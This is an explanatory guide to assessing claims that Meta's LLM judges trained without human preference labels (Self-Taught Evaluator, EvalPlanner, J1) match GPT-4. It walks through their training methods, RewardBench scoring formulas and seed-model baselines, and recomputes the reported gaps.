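# How to assess claims that AI judges trained without human labels match GPT-4

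## The claims and the terms needed to read them

A judge is a language model that is given a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, usually after writing out its reasoning. This is also called "LLM-as-a-judge". OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual choice for much of 2023 and 2024. Researchers at Meta have since trained judges on comparisons that no person had labeled, and report that these judges equal or beat GPT-4. The claim rests mainly on three systems: the Self-Taught Evaluator (August 2024), EvalPlanner (January 2025) and J1 (May 2025).

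### What a judge does

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup. The judge receives the user's instruction, two candidate answers labeled A and B, and an evaluation prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, while ignoring the order and length of the answers. The model must also explain its reasoning briefly and finish with a single letter. The paper's judge cannot declare a tie.

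*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced EvalPlanner, gives a short example. The prompt contains a description of a French pub called The Phoenix, with its customer rating, price range and location, and an instruction to give only the name and the type of eatery. Answer A gives both but adds the location and the price range. Answer B gives only the name and the type. EvalPlanner writes a plan to check that the requested attributes are there, check their values against the text, and look for anything extra. It then follows the plan, faults both answers for leaving out the word "French", faults A for the two extra attributes, and chooses B.

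The complaint about "French" is debatable, since "pub" is a reasonable answer to the question, but it doesn't lower the judge's score. The benchmarks behind the headline claims score only the final letter, so a judge can get full credit for a right verdict backed by a poor argument.

Developers want AI judges for both training and evaluation. In training, a judge can sort a model's answers into better and worse, and methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then train the model to prefer the better ones. In evaluation, a judge stands in for human raters, as on several popular leaderboards that rank chatbots by a fixed judge's verdicts. Wang and colleagues argue for using judges in place of human raters because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, require experts for coding and mathematics, and become outdated as newer models overtake the ones compared. If training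 the judge itself takes many human comparisons, much of that expense remains, which is why there is interest in judges that need none.

### Reward models, seed models and RewardBench

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to make one, which is to copy a language model and train the copy on labeled preferences until it predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. The classical kind, a scalar reward model, returns one number per answer and no reasoning. If d is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

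A judge produces text, whereas a scalar reward model produces a number. The judge also normally sees both answers at once, and it may change its verdict when they swap places. Wang and colleagues concede that writing out the reasoning makes a judge more expensive to run. Saha and colleagues argue that the reasoning improves accuracy and shows readers how the judge reached its verdict. Both kinds of model can supply the training signal for another model, so the literature often calls judges "generative reward models" and tests both kinds on the same benchmarks.

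The seed model is the instruction-tuned model from which a judge's training starts, and it is the right baseline for measuring what the training added. J1's larger version starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that scores 85.4 on RewardBench before any training as a judge. The GPT-4 version in Wang and colleagues' comparison scores 84.3. On these scores, the seed already beat that version of GPT-4, so developers could truthfully claim that a judge built on it beats GPT-4 even if the training had added nothing.

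RewardBench is the benchmark on which most of these claims rest. Lambert and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, released it in 2024. Each of its 2,985 items consists of a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. A scalar reward model wins an item by giving the chosen answer the higher score; a judge wins by naming it. Guessing earns 50%. The items fall into four sections:

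- Chat (358 items) tests whether a model can tell a thorough, correct reply from a weaker one.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) covers both requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code and mathematics against versions with errors.

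The headline figure combines the section scores, so it is not a plain count of items won.

People verified which answer in each RewardBench pair is better, so a judge trained without human labels is still tested against human judgment. In many pairs, the worse answer has a fault that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Lambert and colleagues chose such pairs because raters disagree so often on older sets of human preferences that accuracy there peaks between 60% and 70%. This choice makes higher scores possible, but it also makes RewardBench a weaker test of how judges compare two competent answers that differ in style or emphasis.

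### The headline claims

Of the three judges, the Self-Taught Evaluator learned by imitating its own correct judgments, and EvalPlanner learned through DPO on pairs of good and bad reasoning. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for each correct verdict. All figures below are overall RewardBench scores as reported in the papers.

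| Judge | Date | Seed model and its score | Judge's score | Comparison the paper draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | August 2024 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 75.4 | 88.3 (88.7 with majority voting) | GPT-4 (0125 version), 84.3 |
| EvalPlanner | January 2025 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 84.0 | 93.9 | GPT-4o, 86.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B | May 2025 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 85.4 | 93.3 | o1-mini, 87.1; DeepSeek-R1, 90.6 |

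Majority voting means sampling many judgments of the same pair, here 32, and taking the commonest verdict.

J1's main comparison is with OpenAI's o1-mini and the much larger R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. GPT-4o appears only in the detailed results, at 86.7. The abstract claims that J1 beats o1-mini, and beats R1 on "some benchmarks", which gives a rosier impression than the paper's main table of results against those two models. In that table, J1 beats both models on RewardBench, but that is the only one of six test sets on which it beats R1, and o1-mini stays ahead on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, by 64.2 to 60.0.

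Totals reported to one decimal place can also differ by more than a point between papers. Saha and colleagues list the Self-Taught Evaluator at 90.0, but its own paper gives 88.3. The 1.7-point difference is nearly half the lead over GPT-4 that the original paper reported.

The three rows are also not independent confirmations. Tianlu Wang, Xian Li and Jason Weston co-wrote all three papers. EvalPlanner reuses answer pairs generated for the Self-Taught Evaluator, and J1 trains on EvalPlanner's data. If something about those pairs happens to suit RewardBench, all three judges may score higher on it.

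### What "match GPT-4" can mean

The phrase can mean an equal total score, equal performance in each area, equal agreement with people, or equal usefulness for a particular job. The table above covers only the total score.

Two judges can have nearly the same overall score but differ on individual criteria. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with about 11,000 human annotations in seven languages, covering relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. It scored them with macro-F1, which gives each possible verdict (A, B or tie) equal weight however often it occurs. GPT-5 scored 46.8 and the open model Qwen3-32B scored 46.5. On safety, however, GPT-5 led by 45.3 to 40.0, while Qwen3-32B led by small margins on the other four criteria. A developer who used the total to choose a judge for safety work would miss this difference. Similarly,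 the Self-Taught Evaluator leads GPT-4 overall but trails it by about six points on Reasoning.

Agreement with people is a separate measurement, and the Self-Taught Evaluator has no advantage over GPT-4 on it. On MT-Bench, which includes human preferences between chatbot answers, the trained judge agreed with people 78.9% of the time and GPT-4 79.1%, excluding ties, so the paper's description, "on par", is fair. But the seed model already agreed with people 77.8% of the time before training. Training raised the RewardBench total from 75.4 to 88.3 and agreement with people by only about one point.

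Part of the reason may be that many comparisons have no single right answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 50,000 answer pairs. On average, two judges picked the same winner 74% of the time, but they agreed 88% of the time on narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer or more detailed. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Much of the disagreement came from how much weight each judge gave to qualities they all saw. People also weigh qualities differently, so "agreement with people" always depends on which people were asked and what they were asked to value. Agreement can also be low. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the most accurate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotators 68.8% of the time, while a baseline that always gives the most common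 human verdict reached 66.0%.

Whether a judge is useful depends on what it is used for. A judge that trains another model passes on its systematic errors along with its good verdicts, and an accuracy figure does not show which errors those are. Saha and colleagues leave the use of EvalPlanner as a reward model in training to future work, so their 93.9 is only a test score. A developer might instead want a second judge to check the first, in which case it matters whether the two make mistakes on different pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading judges from different companies made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and estimated that their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A judge that matches GPT-4 too closely, mistakes included, would add very little as a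 check on it.

### GPT-4 as a standard

In these claims, "GPT-4" means the GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o models of 2023 and 2024, which newer models have well surpassed. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which tests the judging of combined text and images, GPT-4o reaches 59% accuracy, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 66% and 75%, and people over 90%. In late 2026, Hossain and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 at 91–93% on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, but at only 71% on average on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety.

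The original RewardBench has lost most of its ability to distinguish between good judges. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, an open scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 97.6% on it but 76.4% on JudgeBench. A new claim to have matched GPT-4 on RewardBench would therefore be weak evidence of how a judge compares with the best available now. The claims of 2024 and 2025 are still worth checking because they concern how much training without human labels can improve a given seed model, which remains relevant even when GPT-4 is outdated.

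### Questions to put to a claim

Seven questions, in this order, separate what such a claim establishes from what it only suggests:

1. What did "without human labels" cover, and where did human work still enter the training?
2. How did the authors compute the total, and how large is the gap to GPT-4 when the same formula applies to both sides?
3. Which sections of the benchmark account for the gain, and did any get worse?
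4. Which GPT-4 served as the comparison, and how did the authors prompt it?
5. How much do majority voting and the order of the answers contribute to the score?
6. Does the gain appear on benchmarks that played no part in training the judge, choosing the checkpoint or designing the data?
7. Can the judge do the job that GPT-4 was doing, whether that is training other models or standing in for human raters?

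## What "without human labels" covers in training

For all three judges, "without human labels" means that no person compared the two answers in any training pair. A rule determined which answer counted as better. People still wrote the prompts, supplied the correct answers to the mathematics problems, and shaped the seed models before this training began.

### The Self-Taught Evaluator's training loop

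The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations between people and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues had Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, sort the prompts by category. They kept the 20,582 that it classed as reasoning, because they expected those to be difficult. Training then goes as follows:

1. Mixtral answers the prompt. This answer counts as the better one.
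2. Mixtral rewrites the prompt into one that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and writes a good answer to the new version. That answer counts as the worse one for the original prompt.
3. A judge sees the original prompt with the two answers in random order and writes 15 judgments. Mixtral does this in the first round, and the judge from the previous round does it afterwards.
4. The researchers discard every judgment that picks the worse answer and keep one of the others at random. If all 15 are wrong, they drop the pair.
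5. They fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct to reproduce the kept judgments, with equal numbers of A and B verdicts. The result is the judge for the next round.

Each round starts from the original Llama model, so only the improved set of judgments carries over. Over five rounds, the RewardBench total rose from the seed model's 75.4 to 83.9, 86.0, 87.5, 87.7 and 88.3.

Whitehouse and colleagues, who reuse this method for J1, give an example of a pair. The original prompt is a puzzle about whether three statements about objects in a line can all be true: a bag is to the left of a table, a box is to the right of that table, and the bag is to the right of the box. They can't, because the first two statements put the bag to the left of the box. In the rewritten version, all the statements are true if the order is bag, box, table. A correct answer to the rewritten puzzle is therefore a wrong answer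 to the original, however well argued.

The method is less reliable when the rewriting hardly changes the task. In a training example from Wang and colleagues' paper, the user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers use the same formula and reach 35%, but one calls the result a "percentage difference" and the other a "percentage increase". The judgment kept for training gives both answers full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, then ranks the first higher because its term is more specific. A person would probably have called it a tie. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many of their pairs are like this.

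The filter in step 4 checks only the final letter, so a pair can pass even when the judge usually gets it wrong. If a judge picks the right answer to a difficult pair 10% of the time and its 15 judgments are independent, the chance that at least one is right, and the pair enters the training set, is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. A judge that tossed a coin would get almost every pair through. This helps keep difficult pairs in the training set, but some of the kept judgments will have reached the right letter by bad reasoning, which the next judge also learns to imitate.

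Even so, rewriting the prompt seems to be a good way to produce worse answers. When Wang and colleagues instead asked a model to write a bad answer to the original prompt, the judge trained on those answers scored 80.7, compared with 83.8 with rewritten prompts. One likely reason is that a model asked to write badly makes faults that are too easy to spot.

### What EvalPlanner changes

Saha and colleagues took 17,588 WildChat pairs from the Self-Taught Evaluator's data and added 4,141 pairs from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with reference answers. For the MATH pairs, they had Mixtral write several solutions to each problem and counted solutions that reached the reference answer as better than those that didn't.

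EvalPlanner writes its plan from the prompt alone and receives the two answers only when it executes the plan. For each pair, Saha and colleagues sampled five plans and eight executions of each plan, four for each order of the answers, for a total of 40 judgments.

Training here also uses the wrong judgments, which the Self-Taught Evaluator's training discards. For a given plan and order of answers, the researchers pair every execution that reached the right verdict with every one that reached the wrong verdict. Three right executions and one wrong one, for example, give three pairs. DPO then makes the right judgment in each pair more likely and the wrong one less likely.

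Training has three stages, each continuing from the last:

- Ordinary fine-tuning on correct judgments of 5,000 pairs, half from WildChat and half from MATH, teaches the model the format of plan, execution and verdict.
- A first round of DPO uses right and wrong judgments of the same 5,000 pairs.
- A second round uses the remaining 17,000 or so pairs, with new judgments written by the model that came out of the first round.

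The second round of DPO raised the RewardBench score more than the extra data did. One round on 5,000 pairs gave a score of 92.3, and one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5. Splitting the same data over two rounds gave 93.9.

A smaller experiment, with 2,500 MATH pairs, separates the effects of the other stages. The seed model scored 84.0. Training it to give verdicts without reasoning raised this to 86.2, and fine-tuning on correct plans and executions raised it to 86.8. Adding DPO, which contrasts good judgments with bad ones, brought it to 90.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from DPO rather than from imitating good judgments.

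Saha and colleagues also tested how much structure people should impose on the plans. Plans written as lists of criteria scored 83.9, no better than the untrained seed model, and plans written as verification questions scored 84.8. Letting the model choose the form scored 86.8. In this respect, EvalPlanner depends less on human design than the Self-Taught Evaluator does.

### What J1 changes

J1 (Whitehouse et al.) uses the same kind of data, about 17,000 WildChat pairs and 5,000 MATH pairs, but the model writes judgments during training instead of learning from a fixed set. It writes five judgments of each pair and receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one.

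The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each judgment with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If four of the five verdicts are right, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right verdict has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one has −2, so the update pushes hardest against the one mistake. If only one verdict is right, it gets +2 and the four wrong ones get −0.5 each. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair at that step. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the judge gets right only some of the time.

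Whitehouse and colleagues tried several other rewards. One variant gives a reward of 1 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, which discourages it from favoring whichever answer comes first. This requires putting both orders of a pair in the same training batch. In another variant, the judge sees one answer at a time, scores it from 0 to 10, and is rewarded if the better answer gets the higher score. These variants need no extra labels because the rule that built the pair already determines which answer should win.

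On RewardBench, reinforcement learning did not improve on DPO. Starting from the same seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, EvalPlanner reached 93.8 and J1 reached 93.3.

### Where human judgment still enters

The table lists the human contributions that remain.

| Human contribution | Self-Taught Evaluator | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that people typed | 20,582 from WildChat | 17,588 from WildChat | About 17,000 from WildChat |
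| Problems with reference answers | None in the main run | 4,141 pairs from MATH | About 5,000 pairs from MATH |
| Seed model already tuned to follow instructions | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1 or 3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B or 3.3-70B-Instruct, or Qwen3-32B |
| Criteria in the judging prompt | Written by the researchers | Written by the researchers, with a plan from the model | Mostly left to the model |

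**Prompts.** Wang and colleagues state that they assume access to a large set of human-written instructions, of the kind that companies collect from their users. A developer with a running chatbot already has these, but one who wants a judge for a new field may not. Someone also had to decide which category of prompts to use, and the choice affected the results. After one round of training, reasoning prompts from WildChat gave a judge that scored 83.5, while coding prompts from the same collection gave one that scored 79.4.

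**Reference answers.** A reference answer in MATH is a human label that gives the correct answer to a problem, and a program can then use it to sort any number of solutions without further help. MATH supplies 19% of EvalPlanner's pairs overall and half of those in the first two stages. The results suggest that this reliance on labels doesn't seriously qualify the claim. EvalPlanner scored 90.5 when trained on 2,500 MATH pairs alone, and its four section scores average 90.6 when trained on 2,500 WildChat pairs alone, which have no reference answers. The Self-Taught Evaluator's main run also used none.

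Relying on reference answers limits where the method can be used next. Mathematics has many of them, but legal advice and eulogies have no equivalent. In those areas a developer has to use rewritten prompts instead, which produce answers to the wrong question and provide little evidence about which of two relevant answers is better.

**The seed model** is the largest human contribution. Developers tune instruction-following models on people's examples and preferences, and a judge trained from such a model inherits that tuning. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their approach needs a capable model that is "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences". Without one, the first judgments would be too poor to learn from.

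By a rough calculation, most of each judge's margin over chance on RewardBench was already present in its seed model. The Self-Taught Evaluator scores 88.3, which is 38.3 points above chance, and its seed was already 25.4 points above, about two-thirds of that margin. The seed's share is 77% for EvalPlanner and 82% for the 70-billion-parameter J1. Human preference data does not account for all of the seeds' margin, because a model also learns a lot about good answers from its general training on text. But none of the three papers trains a judge from a model without preference tuning, so their results don't show how the method would perform without it.

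**Choosing the final model.** Researchers choose the final model from many checkpoints produced during training. Saha and colleagues used 300 held-out synthetic pairs, each in both orders, which kept human labels out of the choice. Whitehouse and colleagues selected J1 by its accuracy on RewardBench, whose labels people had verified.

Wang and colleagues' phrase "no human annotated preferences in the training loop" is accurate. The abstract of J1's 2026 conference version, by Whitehouse and colleagues, less precisely describes the judge as "only training on synthetic data". The answers and the pairing are synthetic, but the prompts and the reference answers are not.

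### How far the Self-Taught Evaluator taught itself

In the main run, Mixtral wrote both answers in every pair and all the judgments for the first round, although the name suggests a model that improves by learning from its own output. The first round accounted for 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained between the seed and the final judge. In that round, the Llama model was learning from another company's model, which researchers usually call distillation.

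Wang and colleagues tested what happens when Llama does more of the work. These are the scores after one round:

| Who wrote the answers | Who wrote the judgments | RewardBench total |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 83.9 |
| Llama | Llama | 81.4 |
| Mixtral | Llama | 80.0 |

With Llama in both roles, the gain over the seed is 6.0 points, or about 70% of the gain with Mixtral. So a model can improve as a judge without help from another model, though by less. In the first and last rows, where the answers come from Mixtral, training on Mixtral's judgments gave a score 3.9 points higher than training on Llama's. Most of that difference comes from the Safety section, where the judge trained on Llama's judgments scored 72.8 and the one trained on Mixtral's scored 85.7.

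However, the size of Mixtral's contribution is uncertain. The same paper's comparison of data mixtures includes a first-round judge that scored 83.5 after training on purely synthetic pairs, which came from Llama according to the caption. If the caption is right, Mixtral's advantage shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.4. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It also reports no later rounds for the version in which Llama did everything, so it is unknown whether that version would have reached 88.

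EvalPlanner and J1 are more self-taught in that their own seed models, rather than an outside model, write the judgments from the beginning. But the answers they judge during training still come from Mixtral.

### Do synthetic pairs beat human labels?

Wang and colleagues also claim that their synthetic data gives better results than human-labeled data. To test this, they trained the same kind of judge on HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with about 10,000 human annotations.

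HelpSteer2's annotators did not pick a winner between two answers. They rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues combined the ratings with weights that NVIDIA recommends:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

The answer with the higher score counts as better, so even this "human" label depends partly on the scoring formula. In that formula, one extra point for correctness raises the score twice as much as one extra point for verbosity lowers it.

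The RewardBench totals by round were:

| Round | Synthetic pairs | HelpSteer2 labels | Synthetic data, starting from a judge trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 | – |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | – |
| 5 | 88.3 | – | – |

In the introduction to their paper, Wang and colleagues compare their best scores, 88.3 and 88.7, with 85.6 for HelpSteer2. But the 85.6 comes from one round of training on human labels, while the 88.3 took five rounds on synthetic data. The model trained on human labels led by 1.7 points after one round and was still slightly ahead after two. The model trained on synthetic data overtook it in the third round and led by 0.7 in the fourth, the last round available for both. Comparing each model's best round gives the synthetic run a lead of 1.3 points, about half the 2.7-point gap between 88.3 and 85.6.

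It is hard to know whether a lead of that size means anything, because the paper gives one score per training run. Wang and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data for one round, and the results give some idea of the noise. Two parts synthetic to one part labeled scored 83.3. Five parts to one scored 85.8, the highest score of any mixture but barely above the 85.6 for HelpSteer2 alone. There is no obvious reason why a ratio of five to one should score 2.5 points higher than two to one. If chance can produce differences like that, it could easily produce a difference of 0.7 or 1.3.

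The last column of the table shows whether labels help as a starting point. Wang and colleagues first trained a judge on HelpSteer2, then used it instead of Mixtral to write the judgments for the synthetic data. The first round reached 87.0, which the purely synthetic run took three rounds to pass. The second round fell to 86.6. Labels seem to have given a faster start but no clear lasting benefit, although two rounds are too few to be confident about that.

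The comparison does hold several things constant. Both runs start from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, train it to write out a judgment, repeat the process over several rounds, and use the same benchmark. It leaves other differences uncontrolled:

- **Amount of data.** The synthetic run began with 20,582 prompts, about twice the number of annotations in HelpSteer2. The filter then removed some of the pairs.
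- **Subject matter.** The synthetic prompts are all reasoning prompts, chosen for difficulty. HelpSteer2 received no such selection. Since switching from coding to reasoning prompts was worth 4.1 points with no human labels involved, the choice of prompts alone could account for the whole lead.
- **The kind of fault.** A rewritten prompt yields an answer that is good but slightly off the question, which is also a fault that RewardBench's Chat Hard section tests for. HelpSteer2's worse answers are worse for all sorts of reasons.
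- **The source of the judgments.** Wang and colleagues describe the HelpSteer2 judgments as "conditioned on" the annotators' scores, whereas the synthetic run sampled judgments and filtered them afterwards.

A fair test would have people label the same WildChat pairs, then train one judge on their labels and another on the rule's labels. Alternatively, the researchers could build synthetic pairs from HelpSteer2's prompts and ignore its ratings. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment. Their results show that their synthetic dataset was about as good as HelpSteer2 for training a judge, which is impressive given the cost of human labels, but they don't show that machine-made labels are better than human ones.

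The result also depends on which labeled dataset is used for comparison. The paper includes a judge trained on human preferences about harmlessness, from an older Anthropic dataset, and that judge scored only 79.6 after one round. Synthetic data would have appeared to win by a wide margin if this had been the main comparison instead of HelpSteer2, which was a much stronger baseline.

A scalar reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, also from Llama-3-70B, scores 88.8. That is slightly above the Self-Taught Evaluator's 88.3 and practically level with its 88.7 under majority voting. HelpSteer2's labels can therefore produce a higher score than the 87.0 that Wang and colleagues got from them. The abstract's claim that the judge "matches" the best reward models trained on labels is fair, but a claim that it beats human labels holds only if the comparison is limited to label-trained judges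 that write out their reasoning.

Saha and colleagues make a similar argument for EvalPlanner, which scored 93.9 after training on 22,000 synthetic pairs. Skywork-Critic, a judge built on the same Llama-3.1-70B family, scored 93.3 with 80,000 pairs, and Salesforce's SFR judge scored 92.7 with 680,000. Saha and colleagues say that earlier judges like these were trained on mostly human-annotated data. These comparisons are good evidence that a judge can do well with little data. They are weaker evidence that it can do well without human labels, because the training methods also differ, and EvalPlanner's own results show that the method can raise the score by several points when the training pairs are identical.

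### Similar judges that do use labeled preferences

Several other judges trained by reinforcement learning appeared at about the same time as J1. Their results do not necessarily add support for training without human labels, because reinforcement learning works the same way whether a rule or a person determines which answer should win.

DeepSeek-GRM, described by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, is the clearest case. The model writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Like J1, it trains with GRPO. It gets a reward of +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer that an existing label marks as best, and −1 otherwise. Liu and colleagues note that the reward can come from any preference dataset. Whitehouse and colleagues put the training data at 1.27 million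 examples for the first stage and 237,000 for reinforcement learning, and they count DeepSeek-GRM among the judges that rely on costly human annotation.

They place RM-R1, another reasoning judge, in the same group. They also name JudgeLRM as a judge trained by reinforcement learning, and list training on synthetic data alone as one way J1 differs from all of these. A good score from any of the three is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning and should not count as evidence for training without human labels.

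The reverse mistake is to credit a judge's training data for a lead that may come from its seed model. J1 beats DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench with less than a tenth of the reinforcement learning data, and Whitehouse and colleagues take its lead on another benchmark as a sign of how good their synthetic pairs are. But the two judges have different seeds. DeepSeek-GRM builds on Gemma-2-27B and scores 86.0 on RewardBench, or 90.4 with 32 samples and a second model to filter out the poor ones. Qwen3-32B, one of J1's seeds, scores 90.9 before any training as a judge, so the RewardBench lead of a J1 judge built on it cannot show that J1's training data was better.

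Newer papers use the phrase even more loosely. *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports a judge that surpasses other generative and classifier-based judges "without requiring extra human annotations". The judge is trained first on a small set of curated data and then with reinforcement learning. The word "extra" allows existing annotations, so such a claim could be true even of a judge trained on human preferences that somebody else collected.

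## Recomputing the RewardBench total and the gap to GPT-4

The Self-Taught Evaluator's published RewardBench total is 88.3 and GPT-4's is 84.3, but these totals come from different formulas. Using the same formula for both reduces the lead from 4.0 points to 2.4. You can make this correction using only the section scores in the paper's results, and the same check works on any claim based on a RewardBench total.

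### The two formulas

Lambert and colleagues first compute an accuracy for each section. In Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, this is the share of items that a judge gets right. Reasoning has 447 mathematics items and 984 code items, and its score is the average of the two accuracies, so mathematics and code count equally.

The original total also had a fifth part, called Prior Sets. It draws about 17,000 comparisons from four older collections of human preferences and averages the four accuracies regardless of size, so a collection with 221 comparisons counts as much as one with 9,000. Lambert and colleagues gave this part half the weight of the others because the data is noisy and the tasks lack a clear definition. The formula is:

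five-part total = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

The alternative leaves Prior Sets out:

four-section mean = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning) / 4

If M is the four-section mean and P is the Prior Sets score, the five-part total equals M + (P − M) / 9. Good judges score around 70 on Prior Sets regardless of M, so including Prior Sets lowers their totals, and the drop is larger when M is higher.

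### The corrected gap

The section scores that Wang and colleagues list, in the order Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, give these four-section means:

- Self-Taught Evaluator: (96.6 + 84.2 + 91.5 + 81.0) / 4 = 88.3
- GPT-4 (0125 version): (95.3 + 74.3 + 87.2 + 86.9) / 4 = 85.9
- Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the seed: (97.6 + 58.9 + 69.2 + 78.5) / 4 = 76.05

The first matches the published total, but the other two don't, because the published 84.3 and 75.4 are five-part totals. Lambert and colleagues list Prior Sets scores of 70.9 for GPT-4 and 70.4 for the seed, and putting these into the first formula gives exactly 84.3 and 75.4.

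*HelpSteer2* (June 2024), the NVIDIA paper that introduced the dataset of that name, gives the comparable totals, 85.9 for GPT-4 and 76.0 for the seed model. It takes the same section scores from the RewardBench leaderboard and reports Prior Sets in a separate column. It came out two months before the Self-Taught Evaluator.

| Model | Total in Wang and colleagues' paper | Four-section mean | Five-part total |
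|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (seed) | 75.4 | 76.05 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4 (0125 version) | 84.3 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1 | 88.1 | No Prior Sets score |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 88.3 | 88.3 | No Prior Sets score |
| NVIDIA's scalar reward model | 88.8 | 88.8 | 86.3 |

On the four-section mean, the trained judge leads GPT-4 by 2.4 points rather than the published 4.0, and leads its seed model by 12.3 rather than 12.9. The paper doesn't report the corrected differences, but readers can derive them from its section scores. The error inflates the lead over GPT-4 by two-thirds but hardly affects the gain from training.

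The lead would also be smaller on the five-part total. The Self-Taught Evaluator has no published Prior Sets score, but if it matched GPT-4 there, its total would be 86.4 and its lead 2.1 points. To keep a lead of 4.0, it would need to score 88.3 on Prior Sets, and no model in Lambert and colleagues' results scores above about 75. Its lead would disappear only if it scored about 52, barely better than guessing. So the judge very probably beats this version of GPT-4 on either formula, by a little over two points.

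### Other comparisons that the mismatch affects

The benchmark's own results already mixed two kinds of total. Lambert and colleagues print a single column of scores, in which models with no Prior Sets result get a four-section mean and the others get a five-part total. This can put two models in the wrong order. Prometheus 2, an open model trained as a judge, has no Prior Sets score and appears above Mixtral 8x7B Instruct by 75.3 to 74.7. On the four sections both models have scores for, Mixtral leads by 77.8 to 75.3.

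Wang and colleagues mark the GPT-4, Gemini and NVIDIA rows as taken from the leaderboard. They do not mark the seed model's row, but its total and all four section scores are identical to those Lambert and colleagues published, so it probably came from the leaderboard too. Their own judge has no Prior Sets score, which is the most likely reason its total uses a different formula from GPT-4's.

Several figures that depend on the seed's score of 75.4 change slightly. The first round of training adds 7.9 points instead of 8.5, and the version in which Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments gains 5.4 points instead of 6.0. Neither change alters what the results suggest about the method.

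The correction matters more for J1's seed model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Before training, it scored 85.4, which is above the 84.3 published for GPT-4 but below the corrected 85.9. Assuming the 85.4 is also a four-section mean, the untrained seed was about level with this version of GPT-4.

A mismatch of this kind is too small to explain EvalPlanner's or J1's lead over GPT-4o. In Lambert and colleagues' results, including Prior Sets lowers the totals of the three GPT-4-class models by 1.3 to 1.7 points. EvalPlanner leads GPT-4o by 7.2 points and J1 by 6.6.

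Leaving out Prior Sets, the fifth part of RewardBench, is defensible. *HelpSteer2* attributes its reward models' poor results on Prior Sets to many competitors having trained on data from the same collections, which would be a good reason to distrust that part. But the omission helps NVIDIA's models more than most. The company's reward model built on Llama-3-70B scores 66.5 on Prior Sets, and it leads GPT-4 by 2.9 points without that part and 2.0 with it.

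### How the weighting decides the order

Even with the same formula for both judges, the size of the lead depends on weighting the four sections equally. The sections differ a lot in size, so an item in a small section affects the total much more than an item in a large one.

| Part of the benchmark | Items | Share of all items | Share of the total | Points that one item adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
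| Chat | 358 | 12% | 25% | 0.070 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 15% | 25% | 0.055 |
| Safety | 740 | 25% | 25% | 0.034 |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 447 | 15% | 12.5% | 0.028 |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | 33% | 12.5% | 0.013 |

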